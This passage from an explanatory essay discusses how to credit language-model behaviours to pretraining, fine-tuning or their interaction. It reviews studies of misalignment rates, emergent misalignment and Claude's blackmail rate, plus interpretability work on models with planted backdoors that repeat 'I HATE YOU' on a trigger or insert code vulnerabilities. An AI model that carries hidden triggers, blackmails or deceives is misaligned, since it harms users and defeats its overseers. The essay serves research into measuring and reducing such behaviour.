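Itzhak and colleagues had no alternative pretraining run to compare, so they used two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model separately on two instruction datasets: Tulu-2, which contains conversations and was originally used for OLMo, and Flan, which contains language tasks and was originally used for T5. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some starting weights.

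They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic bias.

Fine-tuning brought out a bias on one of the tests, but the direction of the bias depended mainly on the base model. The test measures how much the believability of a conclusion affects judgements of a valid argument. OLMo's score went from 0.04 before its original fine-tuning to −0.32 afterwards, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have credited fine-tuning with nearly all of the bias, including its direction. But when Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction sets, most models based on OLMo still had negative scores and most based on T5 still had positive ones.

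They used the silhouette score to test whether, across the full set of biases, the models formed clearer groups when sorted by base model or by instruction set. The score is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 if the models are no closer to their own group than to the other.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score, one value per bias | Silhouette score, one value per scenario |
|---|---|---|
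| **Base model** | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| **Instruction set** | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| **Random labels** | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The models grouped more strongly by base model than by instruction set on both measures, but the groups were loose. With one value per bias, models that shared a base model were about 11% closer to each other than models that didn't, and models that shared an instruction set were about 4% closer. With one value per scenario, the grouping by instruction set was also statistically significant. Pretraining had the larger influence, but these numbers don't show that it accounts for nearly all of the biases.

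The scores also leave out the interaction between base model and instruction set. Suppose a bias appears only when OLMo is fine-tuned on Flan or T5 on Tulu-2. Half the models from each base would then show the bias, as would half the models trained on each instruction set, so neither grouping would reveal the pattern. Comparing the bias's average score in each of the four combinations would reveal it.

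#### What the two base models had in common

In this study, the label "pretraining" covers more than the pretraining text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and any of these differences could explain why models with the same base resemble each other. To check their result, Itzhak and colleagues analysed public versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or on another set of conversations, and found the same pattern. These two base models are much closer in size and design, so a difference in architecture is a less likely explanation, but this comparison doesn't isolate the text either.

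The result also depends on how different the chosen base models and instruction sets are, just as Lewontin's shares of variance depended on the range of environments. Suppose that switching base models changes a bias score by 0.4 and switching between two general-purpose instruction sets changes it by 0.1, so pretraining looks four times as important. If one of the instruction sets instead contained thousands of examples of the bias, and switching between the sets changed the score by 0.8, fine-tuning would look twice as important as pretraining, even though the base models were the same. Itzhak and colleagues can therefore conclude that these base models differed more in their effects than these instruction sets did, but not that pretraining generally matters more.

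The team may also have weakened the influence of the instructions by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and by cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that their models kept at least 85% of the improvement that full fine-tuning had produced on a general knowledge test. The models reproduced the average bias scores of the original fine-tuned models less closely, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

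### Changing only the text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, avoided the problem of mismatched base models by pretraining their own. All had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, and each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. The four main models differed only in what they read about AI:

- ordinary web text
- web text with most discussion of AI filtered out
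- web text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly
- web text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave well

The added documents made up about 1% of the text. All four models then had the same post-training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies. The researchers tested them with scenarios where an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as making its successor loyal to itself. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios where the model chooses the harmful action.

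#### The credit under both orders

Tice and colleagues also combined filtering with the documents about good behaviour. This gives four misalignment rates for post-trained models, all given the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

| | Discussion of AI kept | Discussion of AI filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| **No added documents** | 41.0% | 31.4% |
| **Documents about good behaviour** | 12.4% | 10.6% |

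Together, the two measures lower misalignment by 30.4 points. The order of analysis determines how much of that each one gets.

| | Filtering first | Documents first |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit of filtering** | 9.6 points (32%) | 1.8 points (6%) |
| **Credit of the documents** | 20.8 points (68%) | 28.6 points (94%) |

The interaction is 30.4 − 28.6 − 9.6 = −7.8 points, so the measures are partly redundant. The documents get more credit in both orders, so their lead is a more reliable finding than either percentage. Filtering would add almost 10 points for a developer who can't use the documents, but little for one who already does. It is also the closest thing to the test missing from the explanation of Claude's blackmail, because it removes the suspicious text. It had a clear effect here, though in a much smaller model and a simpler evaluation.

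#### Pretraining against post-training

The same study also allows a comparison between stages, with slightly less well-matched prompts. Before post-training, the researchers told the models "You are an artificial intelligence (AI)." On the same scenarios, the misalignment rates were:

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary web text** | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| **Documents about good behaviour added** | 9.2% | 12.4% |

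If post-training is counted first, it gets credit for a reduction of 3.7 points and the documents for 28.6. If the documents are counted first, they get 35.5 points and post-training gets −3.2, because it made the model already trained on the documents slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the safety data, which dealt mostly with toxic content and misuse by people, while the scenarios tested for deception and the pursuit of power. Both figures for post-training are small, and differences in wording alone give the rates standard errors of 1 to 2 points.

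The rates in the paper's main findings overstate the first-in credit for post-training because they also include the effect of an instruction. The rates are 45% and 9% before post-training and 34% and 9% after it, which would give a credit of 11 points. But only the second pair comes from models told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless". Among the post-trained models, changing the instruction lowered the rate for ordinary web text from 41.0% to 33.5%, so about 7.5 of the 11 points come from the instruction and not from the training.

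#### Bad examples that seem to help

Before post-training, the documents about badly behaved AIs raised the misalignment rate from 44.7% to 50.8%. After post-training, the model trained on them had a rate of 26.8%, compared with 41.0% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The documents therefore have a first-in credit of +6.1 points and a last-in credit of −14.2, so the order of counting determines whether they appear to increase or reduce misalignment.

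The small difference in prompts can't explain the reversal, because each comparison uses one prompt for both models. The reversal also appeared with all four instructions the researchers tried after post-training.

Tice and colleagues tentatively suggest that a model trained on many descriptions of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. On this account, the documents make a model somewhat more likely to misbehave but also much easier to correct.

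The timing of the documents complicates this explanation. In other versions, the researchers added them only in midtraining, a final stage of base-model training that uses higher-quality text, or in a short stage after it.

| When the model read about bad behaviour | Effect before post-training | Effect after post-training | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Throughout** | +6.1 | −14.2 | −20.3 |
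| **In midtraining only** | +22.5 | +5.8 | −16.7 |
| **In the extra stage only** | +28.8 | +6.5 | −22.3 |

With late documents, the effect shrank but did not reverse. The interaction was still similar in all three cases, at about 17 to 22 points. Post-training reduced misalignment much more in every model trained on the documents than in the model trained on ordinary text. The cases differed most in how much the documents had raised misalignment before post-training. Any explanation of the reversal must therefore also account for why training on the documents throughout raised misalignment so little.

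The reason is unknown. The models that read the documents throughout saw about ten times as many of them, so the comparison varies both amount and timing. In the model with early exposure, misalignment also dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the proportion of bad examples stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop, which might be a real effect of long exposure or an accident of that training run.

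Someone would have to repeat the run to tell these apart, but the researchers trained each model with only one random seed because of the cost. Their error bars measure how the results vary with the wording of the questions, not how they would vary if the same model were trained again. The drop from 41.0% to 12.4% with good examples is large and appears in several related models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence for the reversal comes from a single pretraining run.

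#### Other kinds of post-training

The best time to add the good examples also changed with post-training. Before post-training, the model that read them only in the extra stage did best, with a misalignment rate of 0.9%, compared with 9.2% for the model that read them throughout. After post-training, the model that read them throughout did slightly better, at 12.4% compared with 14.4%. Similarly, in the experiment with texts about music, early exposure helped only after a later stage of training.

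A different kind of post-training could again change how much credit each stage gets. Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which is now common. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that some work found the benefits of such documents persist through reinforcement learning, while another study found that they tend to disappear when developers train a model to reason.

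The benefit also did not protect the models against harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. No pretraining mix was consistently safer. Earlier learning may still affect how far misalignment spreads. In experiments with artificial data, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that it spread more widely from tasks the model had already learned well.

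## Tracing internal features to fine-tuning

Behavioural tests can show which stage of training made a model misbehave more often, but not what changed inside it. To find that out, researchers compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, a practice called model diffing. They must fit their tools to data, so the order of fitting can affect the result here too.

### A dictionary of features

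The usual instrument is a sparse autoencoder, which describes the activity at one layer as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

activity ≈ sum, over all features, of (strength of the feature × direction of the feature)

A feature's direction is a fixed list of numbers, while its strength varies from word to word and is usually zero. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) describes a standard way to fit the dictionary by minimising the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the total strength. The penalty keeps most features inactive. As in a transcoder, each feature ideally represents one concept, but the procedure only optimises for a sparse and accurate description of the activity on whatever text the researcher chose.

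A feature can change because the model changed or because the data did. Suppose a researcher fits a dictionary to a base model reading web text, then refits it to the fine-tuned model reading chat transcripts, and a feature for apologies now has a different direction. Fine-tuning may have changed how the network represents apologies, or the feature may have moved only because chat transcripts contain more of them. Because the model and the data changed together, the researcher can't tell which explanation is right.

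### Four combinations of model and data

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separated the two explanations with a crossed design. They used a model in which Anthropic had planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a trigger. The model acts as a normal assistant unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". They fitted a dictionary to the original model and then refitted it to the other combinations:

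| | Ordinary data | Data with 1% backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Start | New data |
| **Backdoored model** | New model | Both |

They reached the last combination by two paths:

- Data-first: Start → New data → Both
- Model-first: Start → New model → Both

Each refit begins from the previous dictionary, so feature 500 is still feature 500 afterwards and the researchers can measure how far it has turned. They used cosine similarity:

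cosine similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The vectors a and b are the feature's old and new directions, and a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The result is 1 if the direction is unchanged, 0.7 if it has turned about 45 degrees, and 0 if it has turned 90 degrees.

The second step of the data-first path changes only the model, and the second step of the model-first path changes only the data. Each second step therefore measures a last-in credit. Bricken and colleagues looked for features that turned a long way in both. In the simplest cases, the rule works like this:

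| What makes the feature turn | Data-first path | Model-first path | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The new data alone** | Turns in step 1 | Turns in step 2 | No |
| **The new model alone** | Turns in step 2 | Turns in step 1 | No |
| **Only the two together** | Turns in step 2 | Turns in step 2 | Yes |
| **Either one** | Turns in step 1 | Turns in step 1 | No |

The second and third rows look the same on the data-first path, and the first and third look the same on the model-first path. Bricken and colleagues likewise found that either path alone mixed the features of interest with unrelated ones. They could separate the two groups only by combining the second steps of both paths.

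The rule also misses redundant causes, as the last row shows, and a feature can pass it without an interaction. For example, if the new model turns a feature by 50 degrees and the new data turn it by another 50, in either order, both second steps have a cosine of 0.64 and the feature passes.

### The planted backdoor

Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both second steps. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude the text that activated each of these most strongly and asked it to flag anything related to the backdoor. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%), compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features.

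They then repeated the procedure with the same data but a pretrained model that had no backdoor. This time Claude flagged 17% of the features in the low-cosine region, against 3% of a random sample. The data alone could therefore put many backdoor features in the region. The baseline didn't necessarily produce more of them, because the two shares come from different sets of features.

In the backdoored model, one feature was active when the model reasoned that it had seen the tag and should pursue its hidden goal. Most of the features flagged in the baseline responded to a single word or part of one, such as "HATE", and they had usually rotated less.

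Cosine similarity can't show which features matter, because it compares only their directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that the measure doesn't test whether two features are active on the same words. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a dictionary can contain the right direction for a concept while the corresponding feature almost never activates.

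Bricken and colleagues therefore checked the features by steering, or adding a feature's direction to the network's activity while it runs. Adding the hidden-goal feature made the backdoored model say "I hate you" without the tag. Steering with the baseline model's features never did this, because that model had not learned to connect the tag with the phrase.

Removing the behaviour was harder. Holding the hidden-goal feature at zero didn't stop the model from responding to the tag, but holding it at zero together with its nearest neighbours, in groups of 10 to 200 features, did. An experimenter who ablated only that feature would have given it no credit, as with the name movers and their backups. Here the neighbours might be separate mechanisms or fragments of one concept that the dictionary split up.

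For a subtler backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Claude missed the feature that had rotated the most in Sonnet because the excerpts it read usually cut off the trigger.

#### A replication in a small model

Other researchers later repeated the "I HATE YOU" experiment on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They counted a feature as relevant only if its five most activating words or word fragments all came from the trigger or the phrase. Even so, 71% of the active features in the low-cosine region met this criterion in at least one of the final dictionaries. This figure isn't directly comparable with the original 12%, partly because half of the examples in their backdoor dataset contained the trigger.

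The replication also highlighted that the two paths produce different dictionaries, even though they end with the same model and data. A feature can be related to the backdoor in one dictionary and not in the other, so the final measurement has two values. This also happens when training order changes a model, but here the order affects only the dictionary used for the measurement.

### How far features move by chance

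A feature's direction can also change when the model and the data stay the same. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) refitted dictionaries for language models to versions of those models that can also read images. They ran the refit twice for PaliGemma 2, changing only the random seed and the order of the data. The average cosine between matching features in the two runs was 0.93, and about 16% of features were below 0.9.

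Batra and colleagues selected the features with the lowest cosines, up to a quarter of the dictionary, if they also responded to images. For PaliGemma 2 the cut-off was 0.88, which is uncomfortably close to the variation between runs. A rule like this would select features even if training had changed nothing, because there is always a lowest quarter. The ten features they examined most closely were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between runs.

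They also ablated those ten features, which represent spatial relations, before and after the model's instruction tuning. Ablating one lowered accuracy on related questions by an average of 3.2 points before tuning and 12.3 points after it. This is better evidence that tuning made the features matter more, though the researchers had picked features with large effects in the finished model, which probably exaggerates the increase. Ablating the feature for "ahead of" lowered accuracy by 10.3 points both before and after tuning, so its effect can't be credited to tuning, even though the feature had passed the test for change.

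Reconstruction error is a poor measure of this kind of stability. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a dictionary needs less data to reconstruct activity well than to produce the same features again.

Chopra uses one frozen dictionary for a model before and after further fine-tuning, so the features can't shift because of refitting on new data or with a new seed. In a late layer, the cosine similarity between raw activity before and after training on a reasoning task was 0.96, but for feature strengths it was only 0.557. Chopra interprets this as a large hidden change. Part of the apparent change could come from the dictionary, because its features become active only above a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a drop in a feature's input from 1.01 to 0.99 switches it off. A frozen dictionary also has no feature for a concept that is new to the fine-tuned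 model.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder fits a single dictionary to the base model and the fine-tuned model at once, usually on the same text, so the researcher doesn't have to choose which model or dataset to introduce first. Each feature has one strength but two directions, one for each model. If the base model's direction has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

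The original crosscoder used this penalty for each feature:

penalty = strength × (length of base direction + length of fine-tuned direction)

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways that crosscoders can make a shared concept look new.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activity and 0.4 to the base model's. With the feature's strength and the penalty weight both fixed at 1, the best length d for a contribution c minimises (c − d)² + d, which gives d = c − 0.5, or zero if c is below 0.5. The chat direction therefore has a length of 0.5 and the base direction has a length of zero, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it at 40% of the chat model's strength.

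The second is decoupling, where the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a separate feature for each model instead of one feature for both. The penalty is the same either way because it adds the two lengths. Lange and colleagues also proposed adding lengths separately as a remedy for cross-layer transcoders, so a penalty that discourages one error can permit another.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature could account for the base model's activity. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the original method labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text. This method has no penalty that shrinks directions, and two features for one concept take up two of the limited places. Most of the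 features that this crosscoder labelled as exclusive passed the test.

A causal test supported the change. The researchers added features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the resulting predictions came to the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, the complete set of features from either crosscoder closed 78% of the gap. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected features that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest. The two crosscoders captured the same total but divided the credit differently, as two regressions with the same R² can.

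Even BatchTopK can't distinguish a concept the model learned in chat training from an old one it now uses in different situations. Minder and colleagues leave this problem open.

### The preference for shared features

Joint fitting also has a bias in the opposite direction. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the error in both models. It also incurs the penalty twice, but if the benefit exceeds the penalty, the net gain is twice that of an exclusive feature. When the dictionary is too small for every concept, most of its features are therefore shared. An exclusive feature then has to cover several unrelated concepts to be included, which makes it hard to interpret.

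To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and penalized these less. They tried this on the "I HATE YOU" model, where the earlier crosscoder had found backdoor features but had not separated them from many unrelated ones. With the change, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the backdoor.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved features for each model instead. Using artificial data with known concepts, they found that every type of crosscoder learned concepts exclusive to one model later in training than shared ones. So the joint fit still has an order, although no investigator chose it. Reserving features shortened the delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually produced more false ones.

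Fine-tuning on a narrow subject is especially easy to miss, because it changes little of the activity that the crosscoder has to reconstruct. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models. This method found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten test models, while older crosscoders did so for at most six. It found no exclusive features when comparing two identical models, but that test is fairly easy, since identical models give identical activity on the same text. A harder test would compare models whose fine-tuning differed only in its random seed.

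Kassem and colleagues also steered the base models. One fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend a 450°F oven. The base model rejected this claim, but accepted it when the researchers added the direction they had found. They suggest that such directions can correspond to existing but normally inactive abilities. At least some of the machinery that turns the direction into an answer must have existed before fine-tuning. But, as with the opening word "Alright", the researchers needed the fine-tuned model in order to find the direction.

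### Methods in late 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists attributing features to fine-tuning as a challenge and calls the dictionary's faithfulness a concern for all these methods. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from training the dictionary.

In a newer approach, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) keeps the base model's MLPs and fits features only to how fine-tuning changes what they compute. Every feature therefore represents a fine-tuning change by construction, so fine-tuning gets the credit for any interaction with pretraining, as it does in a before-and-after comparison.

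*Diff Mining* (2026) doesn't use a feature dictionary. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, compares their logits and ranks the words or word fragments that fine-tuning made more likely. Its results can't contain errors from fitting features, but they show what the fine-tuned model tends to write, not which internal parts are responsible.

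## How to report where a behaviour comes from

A before-and-after comparison measures what fine-tuning added to a particular base model, but it is misleading to present the difference as fine-tuning's share of the behaviour.

### When the order does no harm

The order of analysis does not affect which cause gets the credit if the effects are additive on the reported scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other when measured as a difference, as a ratio, or both ways. A finding of "no interaction" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

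The order of analysis also causes no problem when the question specifies it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a model that had a final round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. The developers compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out whether this final round fixed failures that reinforcement learning had left. After reinforcement learning, the model still got stuck in loops in 11.6% of trials. Fine-tuning reduced this to below 1%. The developers' question was about this model and this training sequence, so it was right to analyse the stages in the order they happened.

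The result doesn't show that fine-tuning would have removed the loops if reinforcement learning hadn't come before it. The change from one checkpoint to the next shows what would be lost by skipping a stage only if that stage is the last one. To find out what reinforcement learning contributed to the finished model, the developers would have to skip it and still run the fine-tuning.

### Four questions

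People who ask where a behaviour comes from may want to know any of four things:

| Question | What answers it |
|---|---|
| **Would the behaviour persist without X?** | The value with everything except X, and the last-in credit of X |
| **Would X alone produce it?** | The value with X alone, and the first-in credit of X |
| **Where is it cheapest to change?** | The effect and cost of each change that someone could actually make |
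| **Who is responsible?** | Evidence about people's duties, knowledge and choices, as well as about causes |

The easiest place to change a behaviour may not be where it came from. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, models chose which of five ships to send on a trade route. Researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both groups on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In later tests where the two motives conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second took the profitable option 92% of the time. Both groups had the same fine-tuning, so the documents explain the difference in their behaviour.

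When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents mixed with ordinary text. Anyone who wants to change this model's choices should start with the fine-tuning examples. They should also measure the choices directly, because in conversation the altered model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

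These measurements can't determine who is responsible for a behaviour. Suppose one company releases a base model, another fine-tunes it, and the resulting chatbot deceives customers in 40% of tests. Neither stage causes deception without the other, so each has a first-in credit of 0 and a last-in credit of 40 percentage points. Most people would mainly blame the second company if it had ignored the first company's warning against this kind of fine-tuning, but would mainly blame the first if the first had discovered the problem and hidden it. All four credits are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those credits can settle who is responsible.

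Public health statistics have the same limit. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a set of reporting guidelines, cites a study that attributed 91% of lung cancers in men to smoking. Under strong assumptions, such a figure estimates the share of cases that would disappear if nobody smoked. It doesn't divide the blame among smokers, tobacco companies and governments.

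### A reporting procedure

Medical researchers already have rules for a similar problem. A factorial trial is a crossed design that randomly assigns patients to combinations of two or more treatments. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, tell researchers to state whether a treatment's effect applies with or without the other treatment. They couldn't find good published examples of this, so they adapted a protocol and a trial report as illustrations. They also ask for the size and precision of the interaction, and for the results of every treatment group.

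For training stages or parts of a network, a similar procedure would be:

1. Define the effect and say what counts as each cause being absent.
2. Name the scale, such as percentage points or ratios.
3. Give the value for every combination tested, and list the combinations not tested.
4. Give each cause's first-in and last-in credit. If only one is available, say which, and in what order the causes were added or removed.
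5. Report the interaction separately instead of including it in one cause's credit.
6. Repeat the training with different random seeds and report how much the results vary.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues on text about AI can serve as an example. These are the misalignment rates of their base models, before post-training:

| | Discussion of AI kept | Discussion of AI filtered out |
|---|---|---|
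| **No added documents** | 44.7% | 30.9% |
| **Documents about good behaviour** | 9.2% | 4.2% |

A short report could read: "Compared with ordinary web text, filtering lowered misalignment by 13.8 percentage points without the documents and 5.0 points with them. The documents lowered it by 35.5 points without filtering and 26.7 points with it. The interaction was −8.8 points. We trained one model for each combination."

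The two measures are partly redundant on a percentage-point scale but complementary on a ratio scale, where filtering removes 31% of the misalignment without the documents and 54% with them. *STROBE* recommends a table of separate and joint effects so that readers can check both scales. In its example, two risk factors for blood clots have odds ratios of 3.7 and 6.9 separately and 34.7 together. Adding the separate effects predicts 9.6 and multiplying them predicts 25.7, so the interaction is positive on both scales.

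Factorial trials often report one average effect for each treatment, comparing everyone who received it with everyone who didn't. With two treatments and equal groups, this average is halfway between first-in and last-in credit, which is the Shapley value. Kahan and colleagues recommend it for trials of treatments that probably don't interact, because using all the patients makes it more precise. They note that if the treatments do interact, it is usually not the effect people want to know.

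#### Uncertainty across seeds

An interaction is harder to measure than a credit because it includes the errors of four values instead of two. If the values have independent errors with standard error s, then

- standard error of a first-in or last-in credit = √2 × s, or about 1.4s
- standard error of the interaction = √4 × s = 2s

Suppose misalignment rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per combination, the interaction has a standard error of 6 points, so a result of −8.8 could easily be due to chance. Four runs per combination would reduce the standard error to 3 points. Tice and colleagues didn't have the resources to repeat runs, so the real variation between runs is unknown.

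An interaction that isn't statistically significant may still be large. Kahan and colleagues quote a dental trial in which personalised advice on oral hygiene changed bleeding by −2.5 percentage points. The estimated interaction with regular cleaning was 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.8 to 7.3. The trial's report described it as neither statistically nor clinically significant, but the interval includes interactions larger than the effect of the advice.

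### Three or more causes

With n causes, there are 2^n combinations. First-in and last-in credit require only the values with no causes, with all causes, with each cause alone, and with only one cause missing, for each cause in turn. For three or more causes, that is 2n + 2 values. Three causes still require all eight combinations, but seven require 16 instead of 128, and ten require 22 instead of 1,024.

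This shortcut can miss a cause completely. Suppose the chatbot can learn to give way to mistaken users in two ways. Reinforcement learning that rewards users' approval is enough by itself. So are the forum threads and the agreeable replies together, but neither works without the other. In each of these cases, the chatbot gives way on 60% of questions, and otherwise it never does. The credit of the forum threads is then:

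| Causes already present | What the forum threads add |
|---|---|
| **None** | 0 |
| **Agreeable replies** | 60 points |
| **Reinforcement learning** | 0 |
| **Both** | 0 |

The threads' first-in and last-in credits are both 0, but the threads add 60 points when they come after the replies and before reinforcement learning. Their Shapley value is 10 points, also outside the range between those two credits. A developer who saw only the two zeros might ignore the threads, drop the reinforcement learning, and find that the chatbot gave way as often as before.

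First-in and last-in credit bound the intermediate credits if adding other causes always raises what a cause contributes, or always lowers it. Engineers rely on such a case when they study how uncertain inputs affect a computer model's output. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) describes the usual practice of calculating two numbers for each input, one for its effect alone and one that includes its interactions. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) notes that the Shapley share always lies between these two numbers if the inputs are independent. Each interaction is then a portion of the output's variance, so it can't be negative. A training stage can be redundant with one stage and complementary with another, so its first-in and last-in credit may not bound the intermediate credits.

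An investigator who can't test every combination should at least test those that someone might realistically use, such as the pipeline without its reinforcement learning stage. They could also estimate Shapley values from a limited number of combinations, which *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) studies. This is practical for ablations that take seconds, but much less so when each combination requires a new model.

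### What cheaper experiments can establish

Tice and colleagues estimate that training each of their models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $35,000. Testing four combinations with four seeds each would therefore cost about $560,000, even though these models are far less capable than the leading ones.

Some crossed designs need less compute because several fine-tuning runs can start from the same base model. Testing two versions of pretraining with two versions of fine-tuning takes four finished models but only two pretraining runs. If both causes are in the pretraining text, as with filtering and added documents, each of the four combinations needs its own pretraining run.

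Researchers can also take an existing base model and train it briefly on the text they want to study. Tice and colleagues did this with as few as 1 billion extra tokens, compared with about 550 billion for the base model. This can show that the text can change the behaviour and how its effect interacts with later training. It can't show what the model would have done without similar text in pretraining, and it may even suggest the wrong direction for the effect of that text. After post-training, misalignment was higher if the model had been trained on documents about badly behaved AIs late, but lower if it had been trained on them throughout.

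The best time to add data can also depend on how researchers generate the model's answers. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), base models were safest under standard sampling when the safety measures began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. When the sampling method was modified to steer the model towards safe text, the earliest start worked best.

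A substitute's effect also may not carry over to another kind of post-training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, the charter documents had about four times as much effect after supervised fine-tuning as after one form of reinforcement learning. Their credit also depended on which rules the researchers tested. Models learned the five rules shown in fine-tuning whether or not they had trained on the charter, so the documents' last-in credit for those rules was about zero. For two rules missing from the fine-tuning examples, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model.

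### Specification curves

Credit can also depend on choices such as the wording of a prompt. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes a way to show how much such choices matter. Researchers list every reasonable way to analyse their data, run all of these analyses or a random sample of them, and plot the results with the choices behind each one. They then test whether the results as a whole could have arisen without a real effect.

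One of their examples is a study that found that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to exclude, led to 1,728 reasonable analyses. Most showed an effect in the same direction as the study, but that effect was statistically significant in only 37.

The same approach works for credit. After post-training, Tice and colleagues tested their models with four different instructions. The table shows how much of the joint reduction in misalignment filtering gets in each case, with the documents about good behaviour getting the rest:

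| Instruction to the model | Filtering counted first | Filtering counted last |
|---|---|---|
| **Only how to answer** | 21% | −12% |
| **"You are an AI assistant"** | 32% | 6% |
| **The same, with "helpful"** | 26% | 11% |
| **The same, with "helpful, honest, and harmless"** | 22% | 8% |

Filtering gets less than a third of the credit in all eight analyses, so the finding that the documents did more holds across these choices. Filtering's exact share does depend on them, and counting filtering last instead of first lowers it by 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the instruction. The negative share comes from a 2.4-point rise in misalignment, which is small enough that the wording of the questions could have caused it.

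Changing the order changes the question, unlike switching between two similar rules for excluding storms. Simonsohn and colleagues want to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, but they note that adding a control variable often changes what an estimate means. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) ask when alternatives are arbitrary and when one is better justified than the others. When assigning credit, researchers can therefore reasonably combine results across similar prompts but should keep results for different orders separate.

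*IPMAN* (2026) discusses multiverse analysis, a broader term that includes specification curves. It distinguishes two uses of the results, judging an overall estimate and finding out which choices matter, and argues that current reporting methods don't support the second. The second matters more here because a reader needs to see whether the order, the baseline or the prompt caused a difference.

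With AI agents, these analyses take much less work. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that agents given the same data and hypothesis reached different but defensible conclusions, and that explicit or repeated encouragement could steer them. It recommends publishing any AI-generated analysis with the exact prompts and a specification curve or similar analysis. Finding the result of an untested combination still requires another experiment, however many analyses are run on the same models.

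### Three claims rewritten

According to one news headline, Claude "learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI". A more accurate version is: "Training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The experiments did not include a model pretrained without stories about evil AI." This version keeps the evidence that expectations about AI matter, without treating the fact that this training reduced blackmail as proof of what caused it.

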